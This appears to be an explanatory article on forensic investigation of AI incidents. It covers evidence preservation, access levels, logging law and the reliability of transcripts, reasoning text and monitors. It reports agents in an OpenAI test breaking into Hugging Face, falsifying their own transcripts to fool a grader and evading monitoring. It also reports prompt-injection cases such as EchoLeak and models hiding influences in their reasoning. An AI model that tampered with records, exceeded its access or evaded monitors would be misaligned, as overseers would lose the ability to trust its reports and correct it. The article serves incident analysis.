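# Telling misuse, malfunction and attack apart after an AI incident

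## What misuse, malfunction and attack mean

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, such as a company losing its data, money going to the wrong account or a person getting hurt. Investigators need to learn what the system did and why. The cause may be misuse, in which a person uses the system to do harm, malfunction, in which the system fails by itself, or attack, in which an outsider tampers with it. Each calls for a different remedy. For example, suspending a customer's account can stop misuse, repairing the software can fix a malfunction, and revoking an intruder's password can stop an attack. The cause can also determine whether an insurer pays, whether a manufacturer owes damages and which authority must be notified.

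### Three claims about where the harm entered

Calling an incident misuse, malfunction or attack is a claim about what caused the harm. *Misuse* is harm that a user or operator (the person or organisation that configures and runs the AI system) meant to cause, or knowingly risked, by using the system. The system itself may have worked as its makers intended. *Malfunction* is harm that nobody intended, caused by a fault in the model, the software around it or its set-up. It includes model misbehaviour, in which the model itself chose the harmful action, whether through confusion, error or a knowing breach of a rule. *Attack* is harm that someone without authority causes by altering the system's inputs, training data, settings or weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds).

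Misuse and attack are deliberate, unlike malfunction, and they differ in whether the person responsible was authorised to use the system. An accountant who tells a payment program to send company money to a private account misuses it. A stranger who gets the same transfer by hiding an instruction in an invoice attacks it. The bank sees the same transfer in both cases. Intent is also hard to establish when investigators examine the model itself. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) argue in *FALC*, a guide to the traces that AI systems leave, that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether somebody gave it a property on purpose or the property emerged by accident in training.

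Research on this question is recent and at first covered only failures. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed a new branch of digital forensics, the discipline that recovers evidence from computers for use in court. They limited it to evidence about failures in AI systems, and one of their founding questions was whether a failure resulted from malicious actions. That covers malfunction and attack but, as Staeves and colleagues observe, leaves out AI that works properly as a criminal's tool. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, addressed that case by asking whether the AI system did it and why. In their example, someone buys a drone, changes its objective so that it drops its load on a person, lets it fly, and then restores the old objective so that the act looks like an accident. Both papers predate the systems that investigators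 now face. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, still consider the 2019 taxonomy useful but say it has little on the document stores and action records that dominate current incidents.

In October 2026, Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported the loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. It is still unclear whether an AI system deleted it. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, according to Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), who checked 253 reported incidents against their most detailed sources in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. If "human error" means that a person deleted the files by hand, none of the three labels applies. If it means that a person pointed an AI program at the wrong folder, the event is a malfunction, because a faulty set-up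 counts as one.

### The parts an investigator has to know

Many recent incidents involve an *agent*, a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out with tools and reacts to the results. The model works from its weights, which are fixed by training, and its *context*: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any documents the program retrieves, and the outputs of tools. An order from the user and a sentence from a stranger's web page both reach the model as text, through the same channel. Tools, which may include a browser, a command line, a mailbox or a bank account, let the model's output affect things outside the program. Ordinary code, known as scaffolding, assembles the context, passes the model's choices to the tools and sometimes filters what goes in or out.

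A developer trains the model, an operator builds or configures the agent, and a user gives it tasks. One company may fill all three roles, or they may be split among unrelated parties. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how this divides the evidence when an agent calls a model over the internet. The company that hosts the model sees each request and reply and the account behind them, but none of the agent's actions in the world. The victim sees those actions but can't tell which account is behind them.

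### One deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of a customer, SaaStr. A production database is the live one a business runs on. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and the user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the loss. An investigator who knows only that the data are gone and that the command was issued with the agent's credentials can't tell whether the cause was misuse, malfunction or attack. The command would look the same in all three cases, so the evidence that distinguishes them has to come from earlier in the record.

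If this was misuse, somebody with authority over the agent wanted the data gone or knew the danger and accepted it. The investigator would expect to find a possibly disguised instruction to delete the data, in a message or system prompt, or a warning that the operator read and dismissed. The agent's steps should lead fairly directly to the deletion. Evidence from outside the system, such as a quarrel with the company or a copy of the data made the day before, may matter more.

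If an incident was a malfunction, we should expect to find an ordinary task, a context that contains only text from people entitled to put it there, and a hazard that makes a normal step destructive. The published account of the Replit case fits this pattern, attributing the loss to a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation offline. In their version, a user reports a broken search function in a demonstration program, a project file explains that testing and production share one database, and the test routine recreates a table in it. An agent that repairs the search and then runs the tests, as a careful programmer would, wipes 1,206 live records. Current models did this in about half of the sessions, but the records survived in all 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database instead. These results support the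 view that a shared database is enough to cause the loss with today's models, but only Replit's logs could show what the 2025 agent was responding to.

If the incident was an attack, the record should contain something that no authorised person put there, such as an instruction in a web page or software package to drop the table, a login from an unknown account that changed the agent's permissions, or a model file that differs from the one the developer released. If someone planted an instruction, the agent should be working on its task until it reads the instruction, and change course afterwards. Finding no planted instruction rules out this kind of attack only if the log holds everything the model read.

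Real investigations start with more than three possible causes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. They list five plausible causes: poisoned training examples, a corrupted entry in the document store, a planted instruction, a model update, and weak checks on the transaction tool. Poisoned examples or a planted instruction would make the incident an attack, an update or weak checks would make it a malfunction, and a corrupted entry could make it either, depending on who wrote the entry and why. Their list omits misuse, for example by an employee of the firm who wanted the product sold.

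In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 62 of 72 incidents with real-world harm had no attacker. Of 89 attacks that researchers staged on commercial products, 88 had one, so someone who reads only security research will expect attackers far more often than they appear in harmful incidents. But 62 of 72 is not a general base rate, because the catalogue excludes incidents with a malicious owner, which removes much of misuse, and incidents that would need model training to reproduce, which removes attacks through training data. The labels for whether an attacker was present are fairly stable. When a second language model classified the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, it agreed on the presence of an attacker in 66 of them, but on the root cause in only 55.

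### Why the classes overlap

Many incidents have more than one necessary cause. The clearest case is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants an instruction in material that a model reads, such as an email, and the model follows it. In 43 replications of incidents in which agents followed untrusted instructions, Wang and colleagues recorded harm in 28% of sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 22% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the instructions, harm occurred in 1% or less of sessions for every model. Removing the planted text therefore largely prevents the harm, and so can using a more resistant model. Both the outsider's action and the model's weakness count as causes under the test "would it have happened otherwise?", so the test can't be used to choose between them.

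Which cause gives an event its name is a matter of convention. Under the definitions used here, a successful prompt injection is an attack because a person without authority altered the system's inputs, and the model's weakness goes into the finding as a contributing fault. Chocron and colleagues instead sort harm first by what the operator intended, so they classify prompt injection as unintentional harm. They call it an "environment-side" failure, alongside "agent-side" failures such as a misread goal and "operator-side" failures such as a bad configuration. They treat the outsider as the proximate cause but still hold the operator's account responsible for the session. Both schemes fit the same facts, but their counts can't be meaningfully combined.

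Set-up also makes the categories harder to tell apart because it affects how much damage an error does. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) described a case in which the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. The developer had given it unrestricted permissions, and backups restored only part of the data. The model made the mistake, but the size of the loss owed much to the permissions. Both are malfunctions by definition, though they implicate different people, and an operator who had read a warning about those permissions and ignored it would be closer to misuse.

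### Whose system

A label also needs to be tied to the party whose system it describes. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everybody else. For the company receiving the queries, this is hard to tell from a deliberate attempt to knock its service offline, while for the agent's operator it is a configuration fault. Both descriptions are accurate, because one is about the service and the other about the agent. The July 2026 intrusion into the AI hosting company Hugging Face was likewise both an attack on Hugging Face's systems and a malfunction in a test that OpenAI was running on its own models.

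An investigator who finds an attack should therefore state what was attacked. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define an AI security incident as one that actually or potentially compromises the AI system's own confidentiality, integrity or availability and leads to harm. They want such incidents reported separately because those involving an attacker call for different information, including the exact method of the exploit. On their definition, the runaway price monitor is not an AI security incident, since nobody compromised the agent. The definition does not mention an attacker, however, so an accident that corrupted a model and led to harm would seem to qualify. An investigator who applies the definition must still establish who or what caused the damage.

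### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Because causes combine, some researchers describe an incident as a chain of causes before classifying it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows this approach from aviation and other safety-critical fields, and sorts the causes into three groups. *System factors* are properties that stay with an agent across uses, namely its training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. *Contextual factors* are specific to one use, namely how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it encountered. *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the term does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind. These errors are closest to the harm, and they result from system and contextual factors.

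These groups record where in the chain something went wrong. Misuse, malfunction and attack record whether somebody meant it to, and with what authority. The two schemes therefore cut across each other, and every combination can occur:

| | Misuse | Malfunction | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | An operator writes a system prompt for running a scam | An update makes a chatbot flatter its users | An outsider poisons the training data |
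| Contextual factor | A user sets a harmful task | Tests share a database with the live site | A web page contains a planted instruction |
| Cognitive error | The model fails to recognise a harmful request in coded text | The agent takes the live database for a test copy | The agent takes a stranger's email for its user's order |

Ezell and colleagues' scheme fits misuse least well. Their contextual factors include vague, constrained and conflicting tasks, but not tasks set by someone who wants to cause harm. The scheme covers misuse mainly through the factors that let it succeed, such as training data with dangerous content. An investigator who used only their list could describe a fraud in detail without asking about the person who committed it.

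The scheme works better for attacks. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that researchers found and Microsoft then repaired. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by its user. Ezell and colleagues identify a system factor, since the scaffolding neither filtered the malicious text nor caught the confidential data on its way out. They also identify a contextual factor, since the assistant could read the mailbox that held the email. They could not determine the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Deciding between these would require the activity logs and the model's reasoning text, and Microsoft's public advisories include neither.

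## Which records survive an incident and who can read them

Microsoft's advisories on EchoLeak left out the logs that might have shown why Copilot followed instructions in a stranger's email. Investigators often lack such records, either because nobody kept them or because another company holds them. To address both problems, Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how quickly it disappears and sort investigations by how much of the system the investigator can examine.

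### From accelerator memory to training data

Digital investigators traditionally collect the most short-lived evidence first, so they copy a computer's memory before its disks and archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule, called the order of volatility, to AI systems. Their version has nine layers, from the memory of the chips that run the model to the data used to train it.

*Accelerator memory*, the memory of those chips, holds activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) and a cache covering the text processed so far. In principle, these could help explain why Copilot complied, but the next request may overwrite them, and sometimes the same request does. Recovering them usually depends on instruments the company installed before the incident, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovery "largely aspirational" with current tools.

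*The assembled context*, everything the model read before a response, is probably the most useful single record for telling misuse, malfunction and attack apart. It is usually lost when the request ends unless the software that serves the model logs it.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that takes orders through chat apps such as Telegram and acts on its owner's computer. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed it on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time and compared copies of the disk from before and after. They found that OpenClaw assembles the context from configuration files, memory notes and messages but does not store the result. An investigator has to rebuild the context and can recover only some of it, because the transcript records edits that the agent made to its notes with its own tools but not edits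 from outside the agent. If an intruder altered a memory file directly, the transcript might show the agent following the altered note but not who altered it. File timestamps could give a hint.

*Traffic in transit* consists of the requests, replies and tool calls moving between the agent, the model's host and outside services. A recording of it could show where stolen data went, or that a command came from an unknown address. The recording exists only if somebody was already capturing the traffic, and encryption may hide its content. Gruber and Hilgert describe an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, in which the captured traffic revealed connections to OpenAI but not the messages.

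*Host memory* is the working memory of the computer that runs the agent or serves the model. It matters most when people run a model on their own machine, where no provider keeps a log. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) studied three programs for running models this way and captured live memory during chats, because a prompt may be in memory without ever being written to disk. Such a prompt could be the best evidence of misuse, but switching off the computer can destroy it. Investigators also have few tools for finding an AI program's data in a copy of the memory.

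*Serving logs* record requests, responses and the routing of each request to a model. They are valuable in misuse cases because they can connect a harmful request to an account. The main constraint is often whether they exist. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. So records of flagged misuse may last longer than records of an accident that no filter noticed. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up, so an owner who discovers the damage two days later and restarts the agent may erase the log of the event.

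*Document stores* are collections that a program searches for material to add to the model's context. A copy of the store can reveal a false entry that steered the model, though not necessarily who wrote it. The store changes whenever somebody adds, removes or re-indexes a document, so a copy made a week after the incident may not contain the entry.

*Agent traces and memory* cover what the agent did and the notes it kept. OpenClaw's transcripts record each tool call with its arguments and result, and a message from Telegram can include the sender's name, account number and the time. Deleting a session only renames its transcript. Old configuration files show roughly which permissions applied on a given date, and a separate history of scheduled tasks helps identify actions that no user had just requested. With some models, OpenClaw sends the user only the final answer, without the reasoning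 or tool details, so a warning in the transcript doesn't prove that the user saw it.

When an OpenClaw agent hands a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instruction as a user's message. An investigator who doesn't know this could blame a person for an instruction that an agent wrote. The transcript also includes only the reasoning text that the model's provider sends, which is a summary for current Claude and Gemini models.

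Other systems keep much less. The AutoGen study recovered no reasoning and no structured record of tool calls. Gruber and Hilgert say this was partly because AutoGen had phased out runtime logging and partly because investigators had not considered looking for such evidence. Their own results come from one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and the program was changing quickly. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers also record the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping basket before and after the agent used it. An agent's log may not show, for instance, that somebody accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

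*Weights* and *training data* last longest. Comparing the deployed weights with a trusted copy can reveal that somebody altered or replaced the model. The training data may contain the examples that taught the model to misbehave, and records of where those examples came from can help separate poisoning from carelessness. Neither provides much evidence about a user who misused a working model. The usual obstacle is that only the developer has these records.

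### White-, grey- and black-box access

An investigator with *white-box* access has the model's weights, its training data and the records of how it was built. This investigator is normally the developer. *Grey-box* access covers the deployment's logs, prompts, document stores, tool records and settings, but not the model's weights or training data. A company that runs somebody else's model usually has this kind of access, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the most common. An investigator with *black-box* access sees only inputs, outputs, timing and other outward behaviour. Regulators and outside response teams often start with this access.

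The terms describe what a party has access to in a particular case, and that access is often incomplete. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt.

Records of what happened during an incident are lost unless someone had arranged to capture them. The records that last are often the best evidence about poisoning or the model's origin, but they usually stay with the provider. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the party first affected by an incident often can't reach the evidence that would best explain it. There is no standard procedure for getting it from the provider, so the victim may depend on the goodwill of a company that could turn out to be at fault.

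How much this matters depends on the cause. If an outsider planted an instruction in a document, the best evidence is the context and the document store, and a firm with good logs already has both. If an employee gave the harmful order, the evidence should again be in the firm's logs. The victim is worst off when the fault lies inside the model.

### Three findings about one financial adviser

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of the financial firm whose assistant promoted a fraudulent product, three parties investigate. They reach different conclusions because each can examine different evidence.

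| | Model provider | Advisory firm | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | White box | Grey box | Black box |
| Evidence | Weights, fine-tuning data and training settings | Prompts, customer histories, document store, tool records and logs of the transaction checks | Reported outputs, a version name and whatever the firm hands over |
| Method | Tracing the behaviour to training examples | Comparing records and re-running the parts it controls | Testing a substitute model that imitates the assistant |
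| Finding | The steering is linked to poisoned fine-tuning examples | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the recorded checks ran as configured | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its source could be the model or its inputs |
| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which only the provider can look at. The provider uses training-data attribution, methods that estimate which examples contributed to a behaviour. The firm can test the possible causes it has access to and show that some are less likely, but it can't confirm that the model was poisoned. A poisoned model and a poisoned input could produce the same outputs. The regulator is studying an imitation of the model, and later learns that the provider has updated the real one.

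The case is invented, so the three confidence levels are illustrations rather than measurements. The "high" rating looks generous. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that white-box methods give indications, not automatic proof, and that results on large models are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The provider also has an interest in the answer because it is investigating its own training data. The firm's finding that the checks ran as configured doesn't rule out weak checks, one of the original suspected causes, because they may have been badly configured.

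A different cause, such as an instruction planted in a client's message, could have reversed the ranking. The firm would have had that message in its logs, while the provider could have searched the weights and fine-tuning data and found nothing wrong. A report should therefore state how confident it is in each claim rather than in each investigator. In the example, the firm's report to the authorities gives high confidence to the poisoned fine-tuning, medium to the path through the firm's own deployment, and low to the behaviour that outsiders observed.

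### Preserving the evidence

Preservation begins with a *snapshot*, a copy of something changeable made at a known time. The investigator copies the most short-lived evidence within reach first, even if something more durable would explain more. The investigator then computes a *hash*, a short code derived from the contents of the copy. If anyone later changes the file, the code no longer matches. A *timestamp* records when the investigator made the copy, which matters because a document store may have changed between the incident and the snapshot. The *custody record* lists everyone who held the evidence and what they did with it. Together these steps can show that a file has stayed the same since collection, but not that it was accurate or complete at that point.

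People trying to stop the harm can destroy evidence before any of this happens. The Coalition for Secure AI, an open project that writes security guidance, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. For a system with memory, the framework's emergency measures include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. Later repairs include deleting poisoned data and rolling the model back to an earlier version. Any of these could remove the only sign of an attack, so the framework also calls for forensic copies before containment, including copies of the document store and the model weights, and for a record of every containment step. Responders may not have time for that when an agent is still moving money. Disabling the agent's tools, another measure in the framework, would stop the transfers and leave its memory intact.

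Responders also need to save the model's raw outputs, because a model often gives different answers to the same input and they may not be able to reproduce the originals. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it either created a scheduled task or edited a file of periodic duties, depending on the context, and those leave different traces on the disk. They could not make the program behave identically across runs even when they held constant every variable they controlled. Its configuration files and folder layout did stay the same, so an investigator can still predict where to look.

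### When the provider changes the model

An investigator who has copied a disk can return to the copy as often as necessary, but an outsider investigating a model on a provider's servers has no copy. The provider may update or retire the model without telling anyone, and then the system no longer exists in the form that caused the harm.

If the old model followed planted instructions and its replacement resists them, investigators who test the replacement may wrongly clear the old model. If the update introduced a fault, they may blame that fault for harm that came before it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the model's name and version with each exchange. This helps, but a provider may route requests between models without showing it, and the behaviour also depends on settings and on the documents the system retrieved.

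Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, document-store state and serving conditions that produced it. They say no working method exists yet. In the financial example, attestation would have let the regulator check whether the model available for testing was the one that had advised the clients. Testing a retired model would also require somebody to have kept its weights. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep a change log for each new version, covering training data, learning methods and the surrounding code. For severe incidents, they suggest secure access programmes that let investigators work with the same version in the same runtime environment.

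### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records. High-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system professionally. Providers and deployers must keep only the logs they control, and other laws, especially on data protection, may change the period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires them to keep.

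For most systems, Article 12 states what the log is for but not what it must contain. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A log for another kind of system could arguably comply without the full context or the exact model version, and the Act does not define model version attestation.

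None of the three articles applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 19, but the European Union replaced that date in an amending regulation adopted in 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI connected with products under the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

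The amending regulation also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, order companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain them, and retain the data and documents it needs to assess compliance. That could turn a black-box investigation into a grey- or white-box one. With some exceptions, these powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. A retention order can't recover logs that a company has already deleted. The regulation also limits the use of the information collected to the purposes of the AI Act, so an insurer or an injured customer would need another route to the same records.

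## How far transcripts, stated reasoning and monitor alerts can be trusted

A log that survives an incident may still be wrong, because an agent that can run commands may be able to change the record of its own run. In August 2026, investigators reported that some agents had done so.

### Falsified transcripts

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7%. Those parts showed an action or a result that did not match what had happened. Every case they found was a small and obvious test.

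The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. In every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose of the tampering was to fool this scorer, not people. That is mildly reassuring about the agents' aims, but a transcript altered to fool a program can also mislead a person who reads it later. The evidence for that purpose also comes from the agents' own reasoning text, which isn't fully reliable.

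The 7% figure doesn't apply to agents in general, because OpenAI had selected the transcripts for signs of the intrusion or of contact with an unsanctioned message board. Agents shared methods of tampering on that board, and most agents don't have such help. Even for the selected transcripts, the figure could be too low, because more skilful falsification would be harder to notice. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler cases and found none, but they could not rule them out, and their first scan for deception had missed the tampering entirely.

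The tampering left traces because agents had to prepare for it, and the preparations appeared in their transcripts. The method could falsify only entries made after the preparations. Many agents also aimed to erase earlier entries, but the investigators found no case of one succeeding. An investigator who finds such preparations can therefore trust the entries before them more than those after.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read. Both accounts could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one Wijk and colleagues read, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The two reports came out on the same day, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

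Even an unaltered transcript may be incomplete. Most transcripts in the study lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agent's working environment had restarted. None gave times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. A transcript also covers only the agent's side of each exchange, so it may show that the agent sent a command to delete a file and received a success message, but not that the file is gone.

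### What the stated reasoning leaves out

Many transcripts include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. If this text always gave the real cause of an action, an investigator could often tell a malfunction from an attack by reading it. Researchers test whether it does by planting a cause. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint such as "the answer is C", and select the cases where the hint changes the answer. Then they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

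Early models almost never mentioned that a hint had influenced their answer, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of the research. In one of its examples, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Researchers traced the model's internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

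Later models, trained to reason at length, have also left hints out. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the rate at which such models acknowledged hints they had relied on was often below 20% (cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026). *Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher rates across several model families, 69.7% when one program judged the reasoning and 82.6% when another did. Any single percentage therefore depends partly on what counts as an acknowledgement. The models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule, so a user's opinion may have swayed a model even if its reasoning never mentions that opinion.

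Models can omit ordinary influences from their stated reasoning, as well as artificial hints planted by researchers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked for ordinary influences with counterfactual tests, which change one suspected cause and run the model again. It found reasoning that left out important parts of a decision, and actions that a reader could not have predicted from the reasoning. It also cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

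A model's reasoning can also make a departure from instructions look justified. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would work faithfully from source documents that conflicted with their alignment training. In 65.1% of the reasoning records from a Claude Sonnet model, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's main failure was to depart from the source without saying so, while its reasoning discussed the structure of the document. Both are older models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. An investigator who read only Claude's reasoning might have mistaken it for sensible caution, and would have needed the original instruction to see that the model had changed its task.

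### When the stated reasoning carries weight

These experiments give more reason to doubt reasoning that omits an influence than reasoning that admits one. An instruction hidden in a web page may have caused the harm even if the agent's reasoning never mentions it. But if the reasoning quotes the instruction and includes a plan to obey it, and the next tool calls carry out that plan, the investigator has good evidence of an attack. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, when a model explicitly reasoned that it should stay faithful to the source, it almost always did, which gives some support for relying on stated plans.

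In the Hugging Face incident, one agent reasoned that it could ask other agents for help by leaving messages in a shared software store, and then posted a request there. The store's own records preserved the message, so investigators can check that the agent carried out its plan without relying on its transcript.

How far reasoning text can be trusted also depends on the difficulty of the task. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but is less likely to manage a long intrusion that way, because it has to keep track of many steps. In a 2025 post for METR, listed in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argued that reasoning text may be highly informative even when it fails the usual tests of faithfulness. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* likewise links the text's causal role to task difficulty. This is encouraging for investigators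 because serious incidents often involve long tasks, but it helps less when the incident is a single bad decision, such as approving one payment.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the question more exact by dividing a run into the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning is faithful, the prompt influences the answer through the reasoning and not by a direct route that bypasses it. The paper proposes three tests:

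- *Sufficiency:* knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer.
- *Completeness:* the reasoning captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer.
- *Necessity:* changing the reasoning changes the answer.

An investigator who can run the model can test whether its answer depends on the stated reasoning (necessity) by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning may be a justification written after the fact. Checking only that the reasoning is enough to support the answer (sufficiency) can't show this, because a good justification would also support it.

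A model's final message to the user deserves less trust than its reasoning. *Lie to Me* found that models acknowledged influences in their reasoning that they left out of their answers. An operator who saved only the chat window may have lost the fuller record of what influenced the model.

### What an alert proves

A monitor is a separate program or model that watches a system's activity and raises an alert when something matches a pattern it is looking for. The alert doesn't show why the pattern occurred. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for services it can connect to. An intruder might run a port sweep, but so might a badly configured program or an agent looking for a way around a restriction.

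OpenAI's responders traced the sweep to agents in a test of hacking ability, and found that the agents were using the software store to exchange messages and get into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test. The monitor had worked and the responders had identified the source, but they underestimated the significance of what they had found.

A second alert followed on 5 July, after heavy agent activity made the store unavailable. This time responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

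Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and that OpenAI's monitoring failed to warn the researchers running the test. OpenAI had mostly applied its monitoring of reasoning text to internal coding work, not to research tests like this one. An alert on 19 July about unusual identity-related requests led OpenAI to discover what had happened, though at first nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face. An investigator who finds no alert should therefore check what the monitor covered before treating the absence as evidence. Monitoring may also miss activity that it does cover. In October 2026, METR reported that a three-week stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had uncovered several new weaknesses.

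OpenAI says its current monitor of reasoning text would have warned its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since many agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what the agents had done, and the next incident may look different.

Looking for more kinds of misconduct also tends to produce more false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads a million runs, of which 100 involve serious misconduct. If it catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are true. These invented numbers illustrate an objection to relying on such monitors. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that misconduct that is detectable in one transcript may still be hard to flag reliably across millions.

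OpenAI's new rule expects teams to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert about it and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that it can respond quickly. That threshold is sensible for stopping an experiment but much too low for a finding about cause, because a paused test may turn out to have been harmless.

### Checking one record against another

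Each of these records can mislead, so investigators look for a second one that would not share the same fault. A dashboard that takes its data from the transcript cannot confirm the transcript, because it would repeat any falsified entry.

The safest logs are those the agent cannot write to. Some of OpenAI's agents edited or deleted log files in their own working environments, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded through a different mechanism. Network logs can be protected in a similar way if a separate machine keeps them. They can show that an agent contacted an outside server when its transcript records only local work.

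Investigators can check the transcript's account of the harm against the final state of the affected system. If the transcript records a harmless test but the customer table is empty, either the transcript is wrong or something else deleted the data. A backup from shortly before the incident can narrow down when the loss occurred, but neither the backup nor the final state can show who intended it.

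Another party's records are especially useful because the agent and its operator are less likely to control them. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the address of OpenAI's software store and the same account with the outside service. The two companies gathered this evidence separately, so an error in one company's logs would not easily explain the match.

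Wijk and colleagues used a similar comparison to estimate how much was missing from their transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and had an AI system search the transcripts for the action that sent each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely sender for six more. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check is good at revealing gaps, but it can miss an agent's false statement if the statement appears in both the message and the transcript.

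### The limits on METR and Redwood's access

OpenAI first planned to give the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It chose the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions about the agents' behaviour and excluded how that behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and own investigation had worked. The investigators also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not test its stated reasons by changing a suspected cause and checking whether the behaviour changed.

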